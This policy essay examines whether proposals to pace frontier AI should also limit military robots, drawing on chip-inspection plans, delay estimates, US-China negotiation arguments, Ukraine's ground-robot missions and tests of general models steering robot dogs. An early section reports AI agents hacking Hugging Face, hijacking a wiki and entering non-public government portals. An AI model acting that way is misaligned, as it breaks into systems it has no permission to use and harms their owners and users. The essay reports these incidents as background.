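Amodei's five principles for legislation do not mention robots. Neither do the claims behind the AI employees' letter of July 2026, as summarised by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Those claims are that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, criticises Amodei for asking too little. Lifland, who writes for Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, wants longer delays and an early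 pause, but these too apply to models. This does not show that any of them considered including robots and decided against it.

Two texts come closer to deliberately limiting frontier models alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, divides the AI race into compute, models, and applications such as factories and weapons. It places almost all safety demands on models and would cover users only if they control weapons of mass destruction, so an army with ordinary armed robots would be exempt. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), written for Forethought, defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Under that definition, an army could keep putting existing models into its machines.

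### Reasons to leave robots out

The harms that started the debate came through software. Besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and in Australia they got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and an app for parks in New South Wales. According to Parrack, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. Rules about robots would not have prevented this. That is a good reason to deal with models first, but a weaker reason to ignore robots, because such agents might hack them too.

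Governments can also count large training runs more easily than robots. Frontier models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies make. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how inspectors could find these chips under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments would tell chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, each using as much electricity as a power plant produces. Sales records would lead inspectors to most of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

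The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors would miss could still matter. If the two countries owned a hypothetical 20 million AI chips between them, that would be 300,000 chips.

The number of models to watch would be manageable. Epoch AI expects tens to hundreds of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by 2030. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Inspectors who looked only at finished models would also miss most of the research. Epoch AI compared three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that less than half of each company's spending on research compute went to final training runs. Plan A therefore includes wider checks. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), each side would declare its compute, train models only in audited data centres, and make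 its research transparent.

Nothing comparable exists for robots. Small workshops can assemble drones, and even a complete count would leave out the software.

Adding robots would probably also make an agreement with China harder to reach. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that economic pressure works only when the concession is small enough for the other government to accept, because no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential. China trails in frontier models but leads in robotics, and a limit on robots would affect its factories, exports and army.

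### What robots need from frontier models

Slowing frontier models would currently do little to slow military robots, though the effect varies by input. Leaving robots out of the limits therefore matters more than it would if the two were closely linked.

Robot makers use general models, but seldom the newest ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) finds that progress in robotics is only weakly tied to progress in frontier models. The part of a robot model that interprets instructions and recognises objects is often a small model that anyone can download. Physical Intelligence built its robot model π0 on one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Figure AI's Helix uses one with 7 billion. Once such a model reliably recognises the objects on a table, a better one does not necessarily help the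 robot pick them up. Robot makers could keep using these models under a limit on future training.

Frontier models matter more for planning. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) expect general models to play a growing role in working out what a robot needs to do, deciding where objects belong, and keeping track of a multi-step plan. Figure AI already connects its robots to OpenAI's models for planning. Pacing would delay better planning models, but Figure AI could keep using the models it has.

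The connection between frontier models and robots could become much closer. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, models above some threshold of ability might control robots themselves or dramatically improve the training of robot models. For example, a model might simulate friction accurately or infer a person's hand movements from ordinary video. A company could then train a capable robot soon after the model came out, without first collecting years of recordings. So far, coding agents have been very useful in neighbouring fields but have not dramatically sped up robotics, which may mean that developers need real-world data.

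By comparing two trend lines, Epoch AI found that the largest robot manipulation models train on about 1 percent of the compute of frontier models elsewhere. It collected models that had been tested on a real manipulation task and estimated the training compute of 26 of them. It fitted one line to the 14 that ranked among the five largest when they were released, and another to the largest AI models of all kinds since 2018. At August 6, 2025, the robot line stood at roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations and the other at roughly 2 × 10²⁶.

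In one respect, the 1 percent figure overstates how much robotics training these models get, because Epoch AI also counted all the earlier training of any general model inside the robot that affected its actions. Among ten models whose robotics training Epoch AI examined separately, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 had the most, at about 10²³ operations, which is closer to 0.05 percent of the frontier level.

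In another respect the figure is too low, because it leaves out the compute that developers use to run simulations or generate training data. Nvidia's Cosmos models, which generate video of simulated scenes, supplied data for an earlier version of GR00T. The largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is above the trend line for robot models. Epoch AI also had too little information to estimate many systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics, and its survey of the field ended in July 2025.

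A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the gap, since many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train far larger models. Epoch AI thinks these companies have too little robot data to use more compute effectively, and that hardware may also limit them. If those obstacles shrink, the companies could quickly apply computing power they already own to robots. A cap on frontier research could even speed this up if it left companies with idle chips and allowed them to train robots with them.

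Limiting frontier models alone would not stop robots at work from collecting data that can be used to improve them. Rivière and Denain consider transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without extensive retraining, the main bottleneck in robotics. In one set of demonstrations of difficult tasks, such as using a key, Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of recordings for most of the tasks, but its robots succeeded only about 52 percent of the time on average. More recordings from more varied places would probably help.

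Limits on AI could affect robots more where training relies on simulation, which needs a lot of compute. In an online forum exchange, one participant expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause in AI began by 2027. Another was confident that this would not happen with or without a pause, and thought a pause would slow robotics as well. The second participant argued that most pause proposals would restrict the supply of AI chips. Scarcer chips would make robot training more expensive, particularly for developers who use simulation to make up for missing recordings. The second participant accepted, however, that a pause would affect robotics less than language models.

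The two were partly talking about different policies. A limit on chip supply affects everyone who buys chips, including robot makers. The waiting period Amodei proposes would only keep an AI company from using a new model to improve its next ones, so it would hardly affect robot makers at first.

A robot carries a few onboard processors of modest power. Inspectors looking for secret training runs would have little reason to count them, because joining thousands of them into a useful training cluster would be slow and awkward. Chip shortages affect military robots mainly earlier, when developers train the models. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls China's chip shortages the greatest threat to those ambitions, and expects Chinese companies to keep using American computing resources for AI training in the short term.

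Factories depend least on frontier models. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) argues that the margin of deterrence against China is shrinking because American and allied industry has failed to field and sustain advanced equipment at scale, rather than because of a lack of innovation. It calls for investment in drones to compete with Chinese mass production. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) adds that large commercial markets increasingly determine military performance, and that the United States has fallen far behind China in robots and drones. Faster models would not solve this unless they also helped people design and build factories.

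### When a five-month delay matters

The proposals now under discussion would delay frontier AI by weeks or months. The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay with a computer model of AI progress. If companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, starting in January 2027, Lifland expects this would delay full automation of that research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

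Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. If developers waited that long throughout the period of rapid progress, the same two milestones would arrive about two and four weeks later. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All of these estimates are medians, and the range around them is wide.

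Suppose an army wants a supply vehicle that can plan its own deliveries. It needs a new planning model, 12 months of field data, and a factory that takes 18 months to build. Work on all three begins on the same day, and the army can deliver the first vehicles once all three are ready. A waiting period then delays the planning model by five months, the top of Lifland's range.

| Planning model originally due | Planning model with the delay | First vehicles originally due | First vehicles with the delay | Vehicles late by |
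|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | Month 14 | Month 18 | Month 18 | No delay |
| Month 13 | Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 18 | No delay |
| Month 16 | Month 21 | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| Month 20 | Month 25 | Month 20 | Month 25 | 5 months |

The delay has no effect if the model was due by month 13, because the army is waiting for the factory anyway. It has its full effect only if the model was due in month 18 or later.

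This changes if one task depends on another. Suppose the army cannot record useful field data until the new model is driving the prototypes. If the model arrives in month 9, the army has complete data in month 21, three months after the factory is ready. A five-month delay to the model pushes that to month 26, and each further month of delay holds up the vehicles by another month. Or the army might accept an older planner, deliver the vehicles in month 18 and install the new one when it arrives. The vehicles would then be on time but less capable until the upgrade.

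A much longer delay to frontier models could hold back some robots. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to reduce the risks from AI to a very low level, and Plan A would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, with models at the level of top human experts. Even the slowest factory would be finished by 2040, so the pause would delay any robot that needed a better model. But models at the level of top experts could do a great deal for robots without further progress.

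*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* predicts that under Plan A, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. That economy would need machines for most physical work, and the next model might control them, so there is reason to track robots even under a plan that limits only models.

### Who gains militarily

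The United States leads in frontier models and would lose part of that lead if only American companies slowed down. Parrack supports pacing on safety grounds and argues that the country can withstand the loss, because its lead in research is only a few months, while its lead in compute is about nine to one and worth several years.

Part of this argument concerns research speed. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but many experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so its research is less than 3.5 times as fast. Parrack estimates that it goes about 1.9 times faster, which is close to the square root of 3.5. Gan likewise assumes that a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its pace at a given level of capability. American labs could therefore give up some of their lead to improve safety and security, then match China's speed with a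 fraction of their compute, or exceed it with more.

The other part is about how many AI workers each country can run. If China has one unit of compute and spends half of it on research, it has 0.5 units left to run AI for its companies and army. If the United States has nine units and spends the same amount on research, it has 8.5 left, or 17 times as much as China. If four American companies each spend that amount, the United States has seven units left, or 14 times as much. Parrack suggests that the United States could set several AI defenders against every AI attacker and still outnumber China elsewhere.

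Estimates of the American lead in compute differ. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, or a little over six to one. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* gives a range of nine to one to twelve to one. It also warns that chip sales to China equal to half of American sales would give Chinese companies a major boost, so Washington could lose more of its lead by selling chips than by pacing research.

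If robot production matters more than models, Parrack's conclusion holds up better than the reasoning behind it. Nine AI defenders may well beat one AI attacker in a computer network, but they cannot stop an explosive boat unless somebody has built a machine that can reach it. A drone whose signal is jammed cannot use a data centre either. A lead in compute is therefore a poor substitute for factories. But if Bauschard is right about the importance of factories, pacing frontier models would also do little military harm.

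This would no longer hold if frontier models became good enough to make up for a weakness in manufacturing. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about China's strategy, which it describes as accepting somewhat weaker models and putting them into robots, drones and missile-targeting systems sooner. China's advantage in humanoids and drones would look much less impressive if American models reached superintelligence while Chinese models were still approaching it. JPMorganChase similarly describes the United States as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on adoption, scale and AI in physical systems.

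It is uncertain how soon China would catch up in models if only the United States slowed down. In Gan's model, a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. The follower initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan takes several of the inputs from an AI Futures Project scenario and presents them as illustrations, not measurements. The results still suggest that the waiting periods now under discussion would be unlikely to erase a six-month lead by themselves.

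In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect pacing to let China win the AI race misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the United States was ahead.

The comparison suits models better than robots. China trails in frontier models, but it does produce and install far more robots, so better intelligence about China's robots would not make that gap disappear. The published figures leave out military robots, so better intelligence could still change how worrying the gap looks. A government that counted every factory robot as a military one would repeat the mistake of the 1950s.

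A few months' lead in models may not be worth much to armies. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint". A very large lead could be dangerous as well as useful. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Pacing might give China less reason to act early, provided that Chinese leaders could tell that American companies had slowed down.

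### What China would accept

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", and to use the threat to get a deal that binds both sides. The most obvious target is China's access to advanced AI chips.

Goldstein and Salib's argument changes considerably if robots matter more than models. A country that is second in models but first in robots is not clearly behind overall. A deal that limited only models would let China keep building and selling robots, where it leads, so China might accept it more readily than their premise suggests. That would also make the deal harder to defend in Washington, where critics could say that the United States had given up its own advantage and left China's alone.

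Throttling would also give the United States less influence over robots than over models. Chinese developers want American-designed chips for training, but Chinese factories don't need American permission to build motors and vehicle frames. If American negotiators wanted limits on robots too, they would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to chips, and this would reduce the compute lead on which Parrack's case for pacing depends. A wider deal could still work if each side worried more about the other's advantage than it valued its own, but it would need far more trust and much better ways to count machines.

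A wider deal would also be harder to sustain over time. In Gan's analysis, a mutual pause holds only while each country has time to respond if the other secretly moves ahead. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a country that cheated could make the same progress in less and less time. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. In Gan's example, both countries would voluntarily keep the agreement until about month 19, or until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much.

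A government that discovers a breach of the limits on models can restart its own research quickly, because it still has its data centres and staff. If it had also stopped building robot factories, and a new one took 18 months to build, as in the example above, it would have no new machines until long after those six months had passed. Governments therefore have good reason to keep robot production out of a pause. They could still agree to declare how many military robots they had built, since this wouldn't require either side to stop building them.

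## How far AI models already run robots in war and in trials

Ukraine's army sends out a ground robot every few minutes, but AI models do little of the work. Soldiers load the robots, steer them and operate the guns on the armed ones. These robots have the most battle experience so far, but they use less AI than the self-driving vehicles American forces are buying or the robot dogs and robotic arms that laboratories have started connecting to general AI models.

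### Supplies and the wounded in Ukraine

Ground robots carried out over 100,000 supply and evacuation missions from January 1 to August 20, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). LB.ua's *Defence Ministry* (2026) gives monthly totals of 7,511 in January, 14,059 in May and 19,969 in July. UNITED24 Media reported that the number of units using such robots grew from 117 to 230 over the first five months. That works out at 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the early growth came from more units using robots.

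The counts are approximate. In April, UNITED24 Media reported about 21,500 missions for the first quarter, but the list published in August adds up to 24,543 for the same months. Units also have a reason to record every trip, because the government's ePoints programme, through which troops order robots, rewards them for verified results.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence planned to contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, and wanted robots to take over all frontline logistics, according to Military Times (2026). It had contracted over 22,000 by about the end of June, according to its *Machines instead of people* (2026), though a contracted robot may not reach the front for months. The first 19 contracts were worth 11 billion hryvnias, roughly $250 million. The average price would be about $10,000 if those contracts covered all 25,000 robots,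 but they probably covered fewer, so the true average is likely higher.

A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms over the last few kilometres to a position. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) explains why armies need help with this stretch in particular. Lorries bring supplies to a point behind the front, where soldiers move them to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally onto their own backs. Each transfer reduces the load and gives Russian drones another chance to spot a pattern.

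In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. Moving 300 tons would take between 1,000 and 1,500 full loads. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine to build 25,000 combat robots to replace soldiers* (2026) reports that robots also lay mines and attack positions. But the manufacturer Tencore says that only "a very small number" of the more than 4,000 robots it has delivered are used in combat, although combat missions are increasing every month (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*).

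Mines, small drones, gunfire, rough ground and broken radio links often destroy the robots. One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His unit lost six robots trying to fetch him before a seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre mission. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot called a Bizon took 12 hours to collect a wounded soldier 12 kilometres away. A drone hit the robot during the trip and it briefly lost its connection, but the soldier survived. Bidochko argues that the first rescue looks disastrous when losses are counted in the usual way, but was still better than sending several rescue teams over the same ground. The unit could accept those losses only because the robots were cheap and had nobody aboard.

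### Who steers and who shoots

One type of armed robot is a turret with a stabilised machine gun and day and thermal cameras. According to *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026), its operator controls it with a tablet from a dugout, sometimes hundreds of metres away. Ukrainian units began to use these turrets in 2024. A person still operates the gun but no longer has to sit behind it.

Some newer turrets have AI that helps with aiming. The Lowy Institute describes a system from the Ukrainian company DevDroid that uses several cameras to help operators detect people and movement at longer range. In July 2026, a sea drone carried a ground robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit and released it on the shore, where the robot opened fire with a machine gun. Bidochko says the gun mount was remotely operated and had an AI-assisted targeting system. The mission was probably the first of its kind,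 but it is not evidence that a machine chose whom to shoot.

In January, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman. A person was piloting the robot remotely and could recognise the surrender through its camera. An autonomous gun would have needed software to do that.

Attack drones give software a larger part in the strike. A pilot flies the drone by radio and watches its video. Near the ground, hills and trees often block the signal just when enemy jammers are closest. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works. A program on the drone then compares each new image with the previous one, keeps the vehicle in the centre and steers into it. The pilot has chosen the target, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres alone. If the program loses the vehicle and searches for another one to hit, it also chooses the target.

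Terminal guidance doesn't require a general AI model, because tracking a patch of an image is a narrow task that a small, cheap processor can do many times a second.

### Fedorov's plan for robot infantry

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister from January to July 2026, set the target of 25,000 ground robots. In September he announced a more ambitious project, the Army of Robots. He told Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*, that he hoped to get robots resembling humanoids to the front in six months (about March 2027) and to carry out an assault with no infantry in a year (about September 2027). Because he had left the ministry, these are the goals of a private project, not commitments by Ukraine.

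Fedorov illustrated his point with an AI-generated video of humanoid and crab-like machines crossing a front line. Livingstone notes that the tasks in the video are too complicated for the robots Ukraine uses today.

The first tasks Fedorov has in mind are much more modest: launching drones, reloading a machine gun and changing the batteries in warning sensors, according to *На Украине собрались строить роботов для замены пехоты* (Есина, 2026), an article in a Russian state newspaper that relays his interview with Forbes Ukraine. He said a first prototype could be ready within a month. He estimated its price at $40,000 to $70,000, falling to between $10,000 and $20,000 with mass production. At the higher price, an army could probably buy several tracked robots for the cost of one humanoid.

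All three tasks are sensible choices because they depend on hands. A tracked vehicle can already carry a machine gun but cannot reload it. A humanoid could also do these tasks in a dugout or another sheltered place. Changing a battery there might count as the "confirmed battlefield result" that Fedorov wants (quoted in Parakilas, 2026, *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*), but it would show very little about replacing infantry.

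Fedorov's second goal may be closer than his first. The Khartiia unit carried out an attack using only robots in late 2024, and in April 2026 robots captured a Russian position. Strictly speaking, an assault without infantry has already happened, with humans controlling the tracked machines and flying drones. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) calls the capture a milestone but warns against reading too much into it, and predicts that ground robots will matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future. After taking a position, infantry also have to hold it through the night, search the bunkers and deal with prisoners.

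### American vehicles and humanoid trials

The Pentagon allocated more than $115 million to ground robot programmes in 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine's Experience Prompts Pentagon to Expand UGV Use* (2026), which summarises reporting by Defense One. About $92 million of that goes to one programme, the Marine Corps' ROGUE Fires missile launcher. Ukraine's first 19 contracts alone were worth about twice the Pentagon's total.

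| System | Job | What it does by itself | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROGUE Fires | Carries two missiles with a range of more than 200 km, mainly for use against ships | Drives, with software from Forterra and Kodiak AI | The Marines are forming their first battalion |
| IBEX, made by Overland AI | Carries supplies and enters high-risk areas | Finds its way across country without constant supervision | The Marines and an Army Ranger regiment plan to buy it |
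| Overland AI's breaching robots | Clear paths through minefields and other obstacles | Still in development | Contracts worth over $34 million in August and September 2026 |

ROGUE Fires and IBEX use autonomy for driving. American forces are therefore ahead of Ukraine's in letting vehicles steer themselves, but far behind in using them under fire. Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, points out that many of the American robots are also more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine is buying. An army can't easily sacrifice six missile launchers to get a seventh through.

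The US Army is exploring humanoid robots through a prize competition called xTechHumanoid. It named five winners on September 29, 2026 (Terrill, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, 2026). Military leaders and technical experts chose them from 103 proposals (TechSpot, *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions*, 2026). Only one of the five is a complete robot. The others are two power systems, a set of fingertip touch sensors, and software.

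The robot, Alex, comes from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a non-profit laboratory. It has 29 joints and ballistic protection, and combines AI with human control. The Army's choice of winners suggests that it sees batteries and hands as the main problems. The Army has not shown that Alex can do a soldier's job, since the judges were evaluating proposals rather than comparing robots in combat. China also seems to be at an early stage. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies and other documents, and found that the country was speeding up research on military humanoids and planning for their eventual use in war.

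Foundation's Phantom has come closest to a real front. Parakilas, citing the BBC, writes that the company has won $24 million in research contracts to pilot its humanoids with the US military. Foundation has given the same figure, so the two reports may not be independent. The contracts pay for experiments and are not orders for robots that soldiers will use. Two Phantom Mk1 robots have also reportedly been tested in Ukraine, but this does not show that they completed a useful task under fire or did anything without an operator.

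### What robots do by themselves in civilian work

Civilian robots provide better evidence about autonomy, because researchers can count how often they succeed. In *Where Autonomy Works*, published in February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks. They reviewed demonstrations, published results and commercial deployments, and interviewed roboticists, but did not run the robots themselves. They left out machines that follow a fixed script or have a human operator, and judged each task by the best robot they could find, whatever its shape.

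| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assemble flat-pack furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connect cables inside a computer; insert small objects precisely; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the rubbish |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
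| Regular commercial use | Pick up varied items in a warehouse; navigate underwater |

Robots are far better at moving than at handling things. An error of ten centimetres can be harmless when a robot crosses a room, but it makes a robot's hand miss a glass. Robots handle objects reliably in warehouses, where companies arrange the shelves, lighting and containers to suit them.

In Ukraine, similarly, robots carry ammunition and soldiers load and unload it. But soldiers still steer the robots, even though navigation is what autonomous machines do best. Civilian delivery robots work in easier conditions. They travel on pavements without mines, in small zones that their operators know well, and somebody can come and move them if they get stuck.

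Newer robots have begun to work in places that were not in their training data. The company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movement, on data from about 104 homes. Robots running the model tidied bedrooms in other homes, though often not at the first attempt. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company put its success rate at 95 percent for T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent for harder items such as jeans. Folding jeans took at least ten times as long as it takes a person.

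Results vary widely with the task. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots still fail about 88 percent of household tasks, according to Stanford's latest AI Index. But some experts have been too pessimistic. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who set a list of challenges for household robots, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected a robot to need a sense of force to use a key, but it only needed enough video demonstrations.

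### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a general AI model helps people who are not robotics experts program a robot. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers into two teams of four and gave each team a robot dog. Only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The teams had to connect a laptop to the dog, read its camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), write a program to steer it, and finally make it find and fetch a beach ball by itself.

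The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, because the other team believed wrong information online and rejected the easiest method. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, so the measured difference may be smaller than the real one. Neither team got its robot dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

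The sample was tiny, with eight people taking part on one day. They were also Anthropic employees who used Claude every day, so the half who worked without it lost a familiar tool.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy repeated most of the tasks in June 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team (*Project Fetch*, 2026). A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction, approved the model's commands and let it move on to each new task. The researchers ran the test three times.

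| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball autonomously | No | No | No |

Ten months earlier, Anthropic's best model could not connect to the robot dog on its own. Anthropic had not specifically trained its models for robotics in the meantime. But Opus 4.7 still failed to make the dog fetch the ball. It got the dog behind the ball, in position to knock it back to the start, but it controlled the attempts poorly and struggled to detect when the ball had gone off course and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program the fetching, so the dog was capable of it.

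For an army, connecting quickly to unfamiliar hardware matters more than the beach ball. Armies buy robots from many makers, and engineers have to get each type to work with the same maps and radios. A model that does this in minutes could save them a great deal of time before the robot reaches the front. It could also help someone use a captured or stolen robot.

### General models at the controls

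The robot dog in Project Fetch could already walk. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They connected models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others to simulated robots and one real robot dog, and varied how much of the control each model had to do itself.

General-purpose AI models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly. Keeping a robot dog upright takes about 83 decisions a second, and the models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Even with the simulation paused between decisions to remove this disadvantage, no model ever got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The best model completed 5.5 percent of its tasks with a simulated arm in a kitchen, and several models completed none.

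The models do much better when a ready-made controller handles the walking and they only have to steer the robot dog towards a goal. On 11 tests of navigation and memory with this setup, Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, with 54 points out of 100. But on one test, where invisible walls blocked the direct route, Opus 4.7 scored 3 percent, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 15 percent. On a long course that models had to plan from a map, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview failed every trial, even after 20 practice runs.

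The simplest aid, telling the model which way the robot was facing, improved every model's navigation, while most additional visual aids made little difference. This is encouraging for military use, since vehicles can carry a compass and motion sensors that keep working when satellite navigation fails.

Berman and colleagues also let the general models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that controls the arm. The supervisor could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. On 40 standard tasks, every general model made MolmoAct perform worse by overruling good movements. The researchers then added three tasks that MolmoAct had never completed alone. Mythos Preview solved a significant share of these, and some of the other models helped a little.

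That second result matters more for war, where robots constantly meet situations outside their training. A general model that steps in only when a robot's usual controller fails would be valuable. In July 2026 the models were still poor at telling when to step in, and three simulated kitchen tasks are weak evidence of how they would perform outdoors.

In the trials with the real robot dog, one model detected the reflection of its target, a table, in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. Another detected a rubbish bin straight ahead but placed it safely to the left, so the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model could use the dog's camera to guide it once around the office corridors. The models missed turnings or acted as if they had already turned.

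### Mud, jamming and enemy fire

An enemy would cause such mistakes on purpose, for example by putting up mirrors after learning that a robot could not tell a table from its reflection. Laboratory tests also start with a clean camera and a full battery, and people reset the robot when it falls. At the front, mud covers the lens and makes the tracks slip, so the vehicle moves less than its software calculates. Smoke and shell holes change a route between trips.

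Small error rates also add up over a mission. If a robot gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only 61 percent of the time. A warehouse robot can call a worker to help when it makes a mistake, which a robot in combat may not be able to do.

The physical limits affect remotely operated and autonomous robots alike:

- **Battery life.** According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots last about two hours. The 12-hour rescue near Pokrovsk would have needed six batteries and someone to change them. Wheeled robots can last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough or sloping ground.
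- **Hands.** Reloading a machine gun means handling a belt of ammunition that bends and sags, much like the flexible cables that robots find notoriously difficult. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug in such cables at human speed and with 99 percent reliability, but they do it in a factory, on identical battery packs.
- **Repair.** A robot that throws a track or sinks into mud cannot free itself. Sending soldiers to recover it would expose them to the danger it was meant to spare them, so a unit will often have to abandon it.
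- **Shape.** Parakilas argues that wheeled and tracked robots are simpler and cheaper than two-legged ones, have a lower profile, and may survive longer.

Unreliable radio links are the most important limit on the use of AI. Meta-Defense's *Ukraine launches procurement of 25,000 UGV ground robots by mid-2026* (2026) identifies the difficulty of keeping a reliable connection under jamming as a recurring technical constraint on Ukraine's plans. Ground robots lose their signal more easily than flying ones because their antennas are close to the ground, where hills, ruins and trees block it. A vehicle that stops when it loses its link becomes an easy target for drones.

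Armies can send the signal through a relay drone or a satellite. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming, but a shell or another vehicle can cut it, and it limits how far the robot can go. Otherwise, armies can let the robot do more by itself. A simple program can drive it back along its recorded route until the signal returns. A robot that can also avoid craters can finish its delivery without a link, and the operator can look after several robots at once.

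But the same jamming makes frontier models less useful at the front, because a robot that has lost its operator's signal has usually lost its link to a data centre too. Jamming therefore favours small programs that run on the robot itself. This may be the main reason Ukraine's machines use image trackers and detection aids rather than general models.

### How soon general models could direct fighting robots

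General models can probably already help armies write and connect robot software. The tests with the robot dog are small, but Opus 4.7 completed four basic tasks in less than ten minutes, and companies have released stronger models since.

The next step would be to let a general model at a command post direct vehicles that already drive themselves. It would decide which robot takes ammunition to which platoon, choose routes and change the plan when a vehicle breaks down. An occasional link would be enough, because the vehicles would keep moving between messages. Self-driving vehicles and planning models both exist, so an army could plausibly try this with supply robots within a year or two. The model could also direct armed robots into position, while soldiers chose the targets and aimed and fired the guns.

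General models will probably need much longer before they can steer a robot through a fight. At one decision every 2.5 to 5 seconds, a vehicle averaging 2 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 to 2.8 metres between decisions, which might be acceptable on an empty track. An attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 70 to 140 metres in the same time. A fast onboard program would have to do the dodging, and the general model could only choose where to go. Progress would then depend as much on that program, and on recordings from real battlefields to train it, as on better general models.

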